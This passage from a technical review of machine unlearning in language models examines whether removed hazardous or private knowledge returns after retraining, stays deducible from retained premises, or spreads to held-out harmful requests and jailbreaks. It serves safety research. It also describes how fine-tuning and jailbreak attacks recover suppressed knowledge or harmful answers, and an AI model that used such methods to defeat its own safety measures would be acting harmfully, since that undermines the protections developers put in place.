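A direct test would need a third group of facts, W, left out of both the unlearning and the retraining. Researchers would unlearn T and V, measure how much of W the model no longer gave, retrain it on T, and compare how much of V and W returned. If W returned as readily as V, the unlearning had suppressed the unlisted facts too, rather than removing them. None of these studies reports that comparison.

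### RMU and gradient difference on related text

One experiment by Deeb and Roger bears on whether unlearning reaches facts outside the forget corpus. They varied the text used to unlearn WMDP-Deduped and compared RMU with gradient difference. RMU did better when the text covered related topics but did not necessarily contain the tested facts. Gradient difference did best when the unlearning data, the retraining data and the test were all multiple-choice questions and the method acted only on the words of the answer. Deeb and Roger suggest that RMU may generalize more.

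This fits how the two methods work, since gradient difference targets particular words and RMU disrupts whatever resembles the forget text. But the experiment used only one dataset, and the related text may have contained some of the tested facts. RMU's broader reach also doesn't show that it removes knowledge, because even the facts it was directly trained to forget came back almost completely after retraining. If a developer's forget corpus is incomplete, RMU may well suppress more of the missing facts than gradient difference does, but retraining would probably bring them back.

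### Later methods on the same test

Several newer methods do much better when researchers retrain on T and test on V. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) suspect that standard unlearning changes a few layers so that they hide knowledge in the others. Their method, KUnBR, finds the groups of layers most involved in the forget set, puts each group back into the original model and applies unlearning to that group while the other layers are frozen. Sondej and Yang's CIR removes the most widely shared directions from each weight update. Xiao and colleagues' MCU also removes them from the forget loss. The table gives percentage accuracy for 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

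| Source and facts | Before unlearning | Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, WMDP-Deduped | 65.6 | RMU | 29.9 | 64.9 |
| | | Gradient difference | 30.5 | 62.4 |
| | | NPO | 35.6 | 58.4 |
| | | KUnBR | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Guo and colleagues, Years | 63.2 | RMU | 24.2 | 68.3 |
| | | KUnBR | 25.9 | 36.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, WMDP biology | 64.0 | RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 |
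| | | CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| | | CIR with MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues, WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| | | CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| | | CIR with MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

With CIR and MCU together, biology accuracy after retraining was close to chance, and the model's MMLU score fell by less than a point. In the same experiment, RMU lowered the MMLU score by about 20 points, and most of the biology knowledge was still recoverable.

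Guo and colleagues report recovery as a difference in accuracy, which can mislead. On the random birthdays, the difference is 7.0 points for both NPO and KUnBR, but NPO had left accuracy at 71.3 per cent, so there was little to recover. Their result for gradient difference also disagrees with Deeb and Roger's corrected one. In Guo and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the birthdays was 80.2 per cent after retraining, but gradient difference had lowered it only to 64.9 per cent. Weaker unlearning may account for the disagreement, or Guo and colleagues may have used the dataset with the duplicate names.

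In 15 combinations of model and dataset, Sondej and colleagues found that RepSelect lowered the probability of the targeted answers, measured after retraining, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method did. These ratios make the improvement look larger than it is, because all methods had to stop after very slight damage to general performance, and the older ones hardly unlearned any hazardous knowledge within that limit. In both WMDP sets, the forget texts cover as many questions as the retraining and test halves combined, so the tested facts appear to have been in the forget set, as in Deeb and Roger's design, although Sondej and colleagues call their test data held-out.

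### What a low score leaves open

Deeb and Roger point out that their test could miss facts that a model suppresses one by one. If each fact were suppressed in a different part of the network, retraining on T would restore only the facts in T. This matters most for the newer methods, because they deliberately avoid changes that many facts share. A low score for CIR or RepSelect could mean either that the facts were removed or that each one was suppressed separately.

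Sondej and colleagues tried to rule this out with an attacker who knows how RepSelect works and concentrates the retraining on the same kind of directions. In the Llama model, this raised the probability of the correct biology answers from 0.017 to 0.023, less than the 0.033 that ordinary retraining achieved. That is reassuring, but the attacker still had only the facts in T. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* distinguishes removal from inhibition by directly inspecting the knowledge stored in a two-layer network, but nobody can yet do this for a whole language model.

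The test doesn't work for skills. Retraining a model on half of a set of programming problems teaches it to program, so better results on the other half don't show that it already had the ability. Deeb and Roger left skill questions out of WMDP-Deduped for this reason. The strong recovery results therefore don't show whether unlearning can remove the skills that much of WMDP's original cybersecurity section tests.

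## Facts that can be deduced from what the model still knows

Even if unlearning removes a fact from the weights, the model, or someone questioning it, may still deduce that fact from other things the model knows, as in the earlier example of Paris and the Eiffel Tower. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) therefore set a stricter goal, which they call deep unlearning. A target fact counts as forgotten only if it no longer follows, by a given set of rules, from the facts the model retains.

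### Camila, Xavier and Wyatt

In one example, the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model has also learned that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. One of the rules is that if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. A model that has lost only the target fact will still give the other two, and the target follows from them.

In symbols, let K be the facts the model knew before unlearning, U the facts that unlearning took away and R the rules. The deductive closure Ω contains every fact that somebody could reach by applying the rules repeatedly. The method has deeply unlearned the target k if

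$$k \notin \Omega(K\setminus U,\; R)$$

Removing the target and one of the two premises is enough to stop the model from deducing the target. Wu and colleagues call the removed facts a minimal deep unlearning set, which means that removing all of them blocks every deduction of the target and removing only some of them does not. This example has two such sets, because either premise can be removed along with the target.

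The set grows as the model retains more facts. Suppose it also retains these three: Wyatt's mother is Camila, Wyatt has a sister called Dana, and Dana's mother is Camila.

| Route to the target | Facts it uses | What has to go |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | The target itself | The target |
| Through the husband | Wyatt's father is Xavier; Camila's husband is Xavier | Either one |
| Through the mother | Wyatt's mother is Camila | That fact |
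| Through the sister | Wyatt's sister is Dana; Dana's mother is Camila | Either one |

Now there are four minimal sets of four facts each. Like the target, a removed premise must not be deducible from what the model still knows. Removing "Wyatt's father is Xavier" does no good if the model still knows that Xavier's son is Wyatt. In Wu and colleagues' data, deeply unlearning a single fact can require removing more than ten facts.

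(The rules are only roughly true. Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, and another rule in the paper, read literally, makes a son-in-law a child.)

### How much else the model loses

Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

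Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that minimal set that the model retains. A perfect method scores 1 on both.

If a method removes the target, the mother fact and the husband fact from the enlarged family, it has three of the four facts it needs, so recall is 0.75. The target still follows through Dana, though. By the definition of a minimal set, any recall below 1 leaves some route open, so this is a measure of how close a method came and not of how often it succeeded. (Finding every minimal set is too hard computationally, so Wu and colleagues generate a sample of them, and their recall figures may be slightly too low.)

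The experiment used 100 invented people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, along with 48 rules for the family relationships. Four models learned all of this and then unlearned 55 of the family facts, one at a time. Each forget set contained only the target fact, so the premises could disappear only if forgetting spread to them. Recall therefore measures spread, but only to the facts that matter for the deduction.

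The experiments included two methods besides gradient ascent and NPO. One subtracts the weight changes that come from training on the target. The other, Who's Harry Potter, lowers the probability of words preferred by a model overtrained on the target. The researchers increased the strength of each method until recall reached 0.8. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Weight subtraction | Who's Harry Potter |
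|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

In the best result, 0.77, the model lost about 160 of roughly 700 other facts to forget one. At a recall of 0.8, the target may still be deducible from the remaining facts. Gradient ascent could make the models forget the target alone with hardly any other loss, so the damage comes from trying to remove the premises as well. Who's Harry Potter scored so badly because its recall stopped rising early, however strongly Wu and colleagues applied it.

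With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 on the biographical facts but fell to about 0.6 on the family relationships. Forgetting evidently spread to family relationships in general, including many unconnected to the target. This resembles RMU's effect on virology knowledge. Forgetting spreads to facts similar to the target, which only sometimes include the premises that support it.

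The larger models did better, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of how facts are connected. They may be right, but four models provide only limited evidence.

### When the premises only make a fact likely

Outside family trees, few facts follow from others by a fixed rule. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that should forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Neither premise seems sensitive. Instead of fixed rules, they use a judge to decide what can be deduced, and they attach a confidence to every fact.

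They chose 200 target facts that a model knew from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model whether possible links between each target's subject and object were true, in chains of up to three facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options. They kept the links to which the model answered "yes" with enough confidence. They then asked a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to rate from 0 to 5 how firmly the target followed from these links alone. The final score is the average relative drop in this rating after unlearning, so 1 means that the remaining links give no support to the targets and 0 means that the rating did not drop.

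The table shows NPO with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. The last column gives the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

| Model and form of the forget set | Score from the target alone | Score with linked facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.989 |
| Llama-3-8B, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
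| Qwen2.5-7B, sentences | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.943 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.929 |

Wei and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model, method and training format. Including the linked facts lowered the score by at least 20 per cent in most combinations and by over 30 per cent in more than half. In one case, a model became uncertain that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred from these two facts that the firm had created it.

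Some drop is expected, since extra facts mostly add support, but its size is harder to interpret. Some of the "deductions" are rewordings, such as inferring that a footballer plays for a club from the statement that he works there. Others rest on falsehoods the model agreed to. One human rater gave 4 out of 5 to a chain that places a whole North Carolina county inside one of its own towns. A model that agrees to false statements too readily will appear to have retained more than it did.

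Methods that removed the supporting links also removed much of the neighbouring knowledge. When a method left at least 80 per cent of the neighbouring answers unchanged, most of the links survived. Premises and harmless neighbours are the same kind of fact, and a standard forget set contains nothing that would let a method distinguish them.

### Questions that run onward from the forgotten fact

Two benchmarks from 2026 also test chains of facts, but they mostly test whether a model can use a forgotten fact to reach another one, not whether it can deduce the forgotten fact. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) take facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph (a network of things joined by named relations). They train a model to forget, say, who directed a film, using only direct questions, and then ask which country the film's director comes from. To answer by that chain,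 the model has to use the forgotten fact, much as it does for an indirect question. A correct answer suggests that the fact is still there, but a wrong answer doesn't rule out deducing the director from the rest of what the model knows.

On Llama-3-8B, NPO scored 0.635 for forgetting on direct questions, 0.406 on chains and 0.209 on reversed questions. A score of 1 means the model's answer has no overlap with the right answer. NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' method, combines NPO on the target with ordinary training on ten neighbouring facts, so that the model retains them. It scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.725 on the same three types of question.

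That second step could be counterproductive for deep unlearning, because the neighbours it protects may include the premises. The benchmark wouldn't reveal this, because Dahal and colleagues deliberately chose facts for their retention test that can't be used to deduce the target. The scores also don't show that the target was removed. In a separate measurement on the same model, NEDS lowered the average probability of the correct answers to direct questions only from 0.943 to 0.786, which is hard to reconcile with a forgetting score of 1.000.

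In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test six kinds of reasoning with questions about the real world and the Harry Potter books, including following a chain of facts, eliminating alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO reduced accuracy by 72 per cent on direct questions and 61 per cent on chains, but by only 31 per cent on elimination and 27 per cent on backward reasoning. A developer who tested only chains would therefore have greatly overestimated how well the unlearning worked against these other forms of reasoning.

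But no single type of question is always the worst case to test. RMU on the same model reduced accuracy by 22 per cent on direct questions and 81 per cent on elimination questions. A model that can still recall a fact but can no longer reason with it has probably lost some ability to reason rather than forgotten the fact.

### Finding the premises and cutting the paths

If unlearning a fact doesn't also remove the right premises, a developer can add them to the forget set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* automates this in three stages.

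1. Search. A program asks the model for facts about the subject of the target, then about each person or thing in the answers, and so on towards the object. It also reads names from the model's intermediate layers that the model did not mention in its answer.
2. Select. Another language model checks whether the facts on each path really support the target, and the program drops the paths that fail or that the target model doesn't know well.
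3. Sever. The program computes a minimum cut, the cheapest set of facts that includes at least one from every remaining path. The cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it.

For instance, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the Harry Potter books follows from Arthur being Ron's father and Arthur being Ginny's father. Unlearning either of those facts prevents this deduction.

The experiment used the 100 facts from the books that had the most supporting paths. The table gives results for NPO. The path score is roughly the share of supporting paths on which the model lost at least one fact, with partial credit for lower confidence.

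| Model | Forget set | Facts in it | Path score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.794 | 0.889 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.926 | 0.777 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.965 | 0.647 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 100 | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

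The cut more than doubles the forget set, and including every supporting fact makes it about six times as large. Unlearning the largest forget set broke Gemma, whose score on a reasoning test also fell to zero, so the perfect path score is not evidence that the unlearning worked.

Unlearning the targets alone weakened or broke most of the paths by which Qwen could deduce them. Some of this damage must come from unlearning spreading to facts that weren't targeted. Some may come from how the targets were selected, because facts with many supporting paths sit close together in the story, and one target can easily be a premise of another.

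Even the better scores can leave a target deducible. The reference graph contains about 32 paths per target for Qwen. If each path were either intact or broken, a score of 0.926 would leave about two intact for the average target, and one is enough for a deduction. The search also misses paths. On Gemma, it found 1,376 valid ones, while a search of the reference graph found 2,794. The method gets worse as the number of targets grows. On Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200.

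### What completeness means here

Two of the 40 invented facts followed from textbook chemistry, so even a forget corpus with all 300 documents would be incomplete. It would also need at least one premise from every derivation of those two facts, and whatever those premises follow from. None of this material looks dangerous, so a search for dangerous documents won't find it, and the developer has to work backwards from each dangerous fact instead.

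The obvious objection to removing the premises is that chemists, doctors and students use them too, and every experiment above that removed many supporting facts also damaged harmless knowledge. The minimum cut limits this damage, but it weighs each fact by the model's confidence in it, which is a poor measure of how many people need that fact. A sensible cut for hazardous knowledge would weigh facts by their usefulness instead.

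The sacrifice may also do little to prevent these deductions. A user can look up a missing premise in a textbook and put it in the prompt, which worked even with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. A model or user that reasons better needs fewer premises and can combine more of them, and Wei and colleagues concede that real adversaries may reason better than their judge. Removing enough facts to block every deduction o4-mini can make may therefore fail against a later model, and a developer who has published the weights can't remove more from them afterwards.

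Unlearning can be useful even if some of the removed facts can still be deduced. The developers worry largely about novices, who would have to know which premise is missing before they could supply it. Errors also add up. If a plan depended on five facts the model no longer recalled, and someone deduced each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, they would get all five right in only about a third of attempts.

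This reply seems right for specialist premises but weak for textbook ones. Removing a fact that anyone can find in a minute makes the model less useful to every honest user and barely delays an attacker. If a developer can choose which premise to remove, the best choice is one that is obscure, hard to guess and of little use for anything else. If every way of deducing a dangerous fact relies only on common knowledge, it's probably better to accept that the model can deduce it and to rely on other safeguards.

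None of these five papers tests deduction on hazardous facts. They use invented families, encyclopedia entries and Harry Potter. According to Qian and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, WMDP has no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The results may not carry over well to hazardous facts. Family relationships follow a few dozen rules that someone can write down, but deducing a technical fact may take quantitative reasoning or laboratory experience that can't be reduced to a list of linked facts.

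A broad method such as RMU might block more deductions than these experiments suggest, because it also suppresses much of the biology surrounding the target. But when Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity, chemistry scores barely changed, so a deduction that starts from chemistry would presumably still work.

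## Harmful instructions that were not in the forget set

Most of the experiments so far removed single facts. But developers often want a model to withhold a procedure, which takes several facts in the right order and the skill to apply them. Nobody can list every harmful procedure, so it matters whether unlearning some of them also affects others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* that it does, and call this the ripple effect.

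### One hundred requests

HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, has 200 standard requests for harmful help, chosen to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues put a random 100 in the forget set and kept the other 100 for testing. For each request in the forget set, an uncensored model wrote a harmful answer and GPT-4o wrote a refusal. The retain set was 1,000 ordinary conversations.

They compared five ways of training on this data. Plain refusal training uses only the refusals. DPO, the standard alignment method from which NPO derives, trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer. Safe Unlearning combines NPO on the harmful answers with refusal training. The other two are RMU and Circuit Breaker, a related method that makes the activations on harmful answers perpendicular to their original direction.

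The model received each request without a jailbreak and with five kinds of jailbreak, none of which appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over these six conditions. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but harmful-sounding questions that the model refused.

| Method | Mistral-7B, training requests | Mistral-7B, held-out requests | Llama-3.1-8B, training requests | Llama-3.1-8B, held-out requests | Harmless questions refused (Mistral, Llama) |
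|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 81 | 64 | 71 | 3, 4 |
| Refusal training | 59 | 62 | 63 | 62 | 6, 4 |
| DPO, stronger setting | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 24, 36 |
| RMU | 14 | 19 | 3 | 5 | 2, 12 |
| Circuit Breaker | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 10, 5 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7, 30 |

On average, every method except refusal training reduced harmful answers to the held-out requests almost as much as to the training requests. The classifier that judged the answers is right about 94.5 per cent of the time, so differences of a few points mean little. Some weak spots remained, such as an automated attack that still got harmful answers from Mistral to 26 per cent of the held-out requests after Safe Unlearning. The effect also appeared in larger models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in which Safe Unlearning cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 43 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

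### From held-out requests to held-out categories

The paper's title implies more than this experiment tests. Zhang and colleagues held out individual requests rather than whole categories, and a random half of HarmBench very probably contains several requests of each kind. The results therefore don't show that unlearning one kind of crime makes a model unlearn another.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the Circuit Breaker method, tests whether forgetting extends to harmful instructions outside the forget set. It divides the training data into six categories of harm, trains a separate model on each, and tests every model on all six. Forgetting was strong within the training category, but in other categories it depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. Training on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities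 carried over better than training on cybercrime alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their unlearned Llama model on 240 questions from 16 risk categories of another benchmark, using one automated attack. The model did worse on discrimination, hate and harm to children, and on requests whose harmfulness depends on context, such as some privacy questions. Requests for persuasive articles also succeeded more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the knowledge behind such articles is too dispersed to unlearn. Two sets of instructions for the same task share most of their steps, whereas two misleading articles may share no arguments. But such articles look much like ordinary writing, so the model may not have treated them as the kind of text it had learned to avoid.

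Unlearning more examples doesn't guarantee wider reach. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples while training four small models to keep their medical abilities. The models answered no plain harmful questions from two other datasets, but they still answered between 21 and 42 per cent of the same questions when a jailbreak disguised them. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 42 per cent, up from 29 per cent before unlearning. The medical training probably explains the increase, because on its own it raised the figure to 46 per cent.

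Their alternative replaces the forget corpus with a list of what the model should keep. The model generates text freely, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards random guessing, while ordinary training preserves the listed abilities. In the medical experiments, disguised requests then succeeded at most 0.3 per cent of the time. The method suits a medical assistant but not a general one, because it deliberately removes harmless abilities too.

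The spread of unlearning can also make a model less safe. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models that unlearned their refusals in one area also refused less in unrelated areas.

### Why harmful answers might go together

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to similarities between harmful answers. In the original model's final-layer activations, harmful answers formed one cluster and harmless answers another. The harmful answers look alike however someone phrases the request. Harmful requests also clustered, but jailbreaks moved them out of that cluster. This would explain why refusal training, which teaches a model to react to requests, fails on disguised ones.

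Zhang and colleagues also looked at which words the model had become less likely to produce. In one held-out answer, the probability of the word that opens a list of steps fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion. In another, a step that also occurs in the training answers fell from 0.15 to about two in ten million. A word from a third answer, which they classify as unseen in training, fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. In a harmless answer, the probability of the same kind of opening stayed at 0.93, so the model had unlearned the phrase only in harmful answers.

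The stock opening fell furthest and the specific content fell least, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned not to begin such an answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from single words in selected answers.

On whole answers to held-out requests, Llama's perplexity rose from 1.7 to about 589,000 after Safe Unlearning. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point.) The same model generated these test answers and the harmful answers used in training, so some of the increase may come from Llama unlearning that model's style. This problem doesn't affect the drop in harmful answers, which was measured on text the unlearned models generated.

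A cluster on a plot doesn't prove that harmful answers share any machinery. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by removing weights. For every weight W, they calculated

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where 𝓛 is the model's error on a harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. They took the weights with the strongest negative scores, excluded those that also matter for ordinary tasks and set the rest to zero. This changed about one weight in 100,000 or fewer.

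They then selected weights using one category of harm and tested the model on another, leaving out any training request that belonged to both. Changing the weights selected from malware answers also substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights selected for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but hardly overlapped with those selected for trivia questions. This experiment is much stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the clusters are, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the harmful answers decreased.

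Orgad and colleagues think that safety training creates much of this separation. In one series of checkpoints from the same model, they removed the weights and also disabled refusals. This lowered the harmfulness score by 38.5 per cent before preference training and by 83.1 per cent after it, while trivia accuracy fell by at most five points. If they are right, forgetting may spread to whatever the developer has already trained the model to refuse, including related harmless material. Their altered Llama model refused 70 per cent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2 per cent.

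Mistral doesn't fit this explanation well. Zhang and colleagues used a version with no explicit safety training, and the same procedure lowered its harmfulness by only 12 per cent once refusals were disabled. Yet the ripple effect was strong in that model, even with RMU and Circuit Breaker, which don't train on refusals. The methods may create some of the shared mechanism themselves.

### Did the models lose the instructions?

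Triantafillou and colleagues say the models unlearned the ability to respond harmfully. This fits the results better than Zhang and colleagues' claim that the models unlearned harmful knowledge. Zhang and colleagues define knowledge to include anything a harmful answer needs, even the wording of an offensive joke.

The DPO result supports the same conclusion. DPO teaches a preference between two answers, and its effects spread as much as those of the methods designed for unlearning. Zhang and colleagues count DPO as unlearning when it makes harmful answers very unlikely, but any strong enough aversion would meet that standard.

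They also asked 100 harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge as the harmful answers, such as how a system works rather than how to abuse it. The Llama model still gave useful answers to 97 per cent and the Mistral model to 99 per cent. This is good for ordinary users, but it also means that much of the knowledge needed for the harmful instructions was still available, although the questions didn't cover the most dangerous details.

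Researchers could distinguish lost knowledge from a lost tendency to answer by retraining the unlearned model on harmful answers that contain none of the knowledge in question. They would then ask the model for instructions not covered in the retraining and have experts check whether those would work. Such retraining teaches a model to comply, and perhaps to write instructions in general, which is why Deeb and Roger's test can't cover skills. But it can't supply technical details missing from the retraining answers, so any such details the model got right must already have been in its weights.

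Zhang and colleagues report no retraining test. Sondej and colleagues ran a partial one on requests about animal abuse, using 371 examples for unlearning, another 371 for retraining and 128 for testing. Standard unlearning methods made harmful answers less likely, but retraining completely reversed this. Such answers need little specialist knowledge, so the result mostly shows that the tendency to give them came back.

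After RepSelect, the probability per token was still 13 per cent below that of the original model. Sondej and colleagues point out that over a 50-token answer this leaves

$$0.87^{50}\approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1 per cent of the original probability. That is correct for one exact answer, but a model can word a harmful reply in countless ways, and the calculation doesn't show that harmful replies as a whole became a thousand times rarer.

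Orgad and colleagues came closer to the full test by training their altered models on 30 harmful examples, after which harmful answers largely returned. Thirty examples can hardly teach the details of every category, so much of the knowledge must have survived. But the recovery was incomplete. Another language model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median was 9 for models with all their weights, while the altered models had many more scores between 1 and 4. Some of their answers had the right format but almost no usable content.

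Orgad and colleagues conclude that they damaged the models' ability to produce harmful answers but left the knowledge largely intact. They also cite the models' continued ability to explain why a request is harmful, but this is weaker evidence, because someone can explain why malware is dangerous without being able to write any. The incomplete recovery could mean that some knowledge was lost, or only that 30 examples were too few to repair the damage. Because they removed weights directly instead of training on a forget set, their result doesn't settle what happened in Zhang and colleagues' models.

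### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

If the ripple effect is mainly a change in how models respond, it is weak evidence of how far the unlearning of technical facts reaches. Orgad and colleagues found in a control experiment that their procedure could separate harmful answers from a model's other abilities, but could not do the same for factual knowledge.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* also finds that one method doesn't suit both hazardous knowledge and toxic language. It used a variant of RMU to unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity documents in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The same objective reduced toxic language by only 2 to 3 per cent when applied to toxic text.

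The paper then trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to find the direction in the activations that marks toxic text. In Llama, this direction changed considerably between layers, so modifying one layer would miss much of it. Even a new objective that removes the direction found at each of nine layers reduced toxicity by only 6 to 24 per cent, with some loss of general knowledge.

Even if a method's effects spread well across harmful requests, they may therefore not spread well across hazardous facts. The paper doesn't test whether unlearning toxic text makes a model worse at biology questions, or the reverse.

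### Multi-step and practical tasks

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether unlearning hazardous facts makes a model worse at practical tasks that depend on them. The comparison of objectives measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. WMDP's cybersecurity section includes some skill questions, but choosing the right interpretation of a piece of code is far from completing a task.

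The nearest results concern harmful requests. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* added examples of harmful tool use to the forget set, then gave a Llama model 100 requests to use software tools for harmful actions. Compliance fell by more than 80 per cent, while performance on a standard test of tool use held up. Orgad and colleagues' altered models also lost a harmful use of their skills but kept most of their ability to program and do mathematics.

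Unlearning facts could still disrupt a long task, because one missing detail may make it fail. Researchers could test what a model had lost by giving it a harmless task of similar structure that depends on unlearned facts, first without those facts in the prompt and then with them. If supplying the facts restored its performance, the model would have kept the skill of applying them. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information from a prompt, which suggests that supplying the facts would often restore performance.

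## Forget requests that cover only part of what the model memorized

Teaching a model a known set of facts, unlearning some of them and testing the rest gives a cleaner test than WMDP allows. Two studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, models forgot records left out of the forget request about as well as those included in it, while in the other they forgot little beyond the request.

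### Personal records from the Enron emails

*PrivUn* used personal details, such as email addresses, from about 500,000 Enron emails that a US regulator had made public. The researchers used one template to turn these details into questions, each asking for one detail about one person. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on these records and on news articles, then used 19 methods to unlearn between 5 and 100 per cent of the records.

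The table gives the percentage of records that the unlearned models revealed when asked for them directly, before and after retraining on 50 examples. In these tests, the forget set contained 20 per cent of the records.

| Model | Direct question, listed | Direct question, unlisted | After retraining, listed | After retraining, unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning (all records) | 14.5 | 14.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
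| Never trained on the records | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 16.7 | 15.4 | 67.7 | 66.4 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 20.3 |

Listed and unlisted records fared almost the same with every method. With gradient ascent and NPO, a forget set of 5 per cent was enough to bring both below 1 per cent on direct questions. But retraining brought most of both back, so these methods had mainly suppressed them. RMU came closest to the model that had never seen the records. Its score on questions about the news fell from 27.4 to 8.4, although its MMLU score fell by only about two points. (The comparison is rough, because the RMU model got ten passes over the 50 examples and the model that had never seen the records got three.)

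A larger forget set sometimes helped under the harder test. When the set held half the records, retraining recovered 32.5 per cent of the unlisted records after gradient ascent, down from 54.7 per cent with a smaller set. After NPO, retraining still recovered 56.6 per cent.

The researchers also looked for what predicts which unlisted records a model forgets. Closeness in the network of who emailed whom had no correlation with forgetting (−0.05). One person with close ties to people in the forget set had a record that became about 42 times more likely after unlearning. Similarity of the model's activations correlated weakly, at 0.36 at best. The best predictor was the dot product of two records' gradients, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. (A record's gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the model's error on it fastest.)

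*PrivUn* concludes that forgetting of personal data doesn't follow logical links. But the email network is a weak test of this, because knowing whom someone writes to doesn't let anyone deduce their address.

The researchers then used gradients to choose the forget set. When they used the 10 per cent of records whose gradients best matched the average gradient, retraining recovered 32.2 per cent of the records, about as few as when they used a random half. The method can shrink a complete forget corpus, but a developer with a partial one can't compute the average, because it is taken over all the records that the model should forget.

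### Five facts listed, five left out

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama model about the 200 invented authors in *TOFU*. The model learned ten facts about each of 20 target authors and 20 facts about each of the other 180. The first forget set listed five of the ten facts about each target author. The second added five facts per target author that the model had never seen. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

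| Facts | Before | Listed facts only | Listed and never-seen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Left out, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model assigned lower probability to the facts left out of the forget request, but the drop was hardly larger than for facts about unrelated authors. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to general damage to the model.

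They support this with a decomposition of the gradients. A step of gradient ascent on a forget set F moves the weights by η g_F, where η is the step size and g_F the gradient of the error on F. For a small step, the error on any set D then rises by about

$$\Delta L_F(D)\approx \eta\,\langle g_F,\,g_D\rangle$$

The inner product is large if the two gradients point the same way and zero if they are perpendicular. *PrivUn* correlated forgetting with this inner product, so calculus nearly guarantees a high correlation. The correlation doesn't explain why gradients align for some records and not others.

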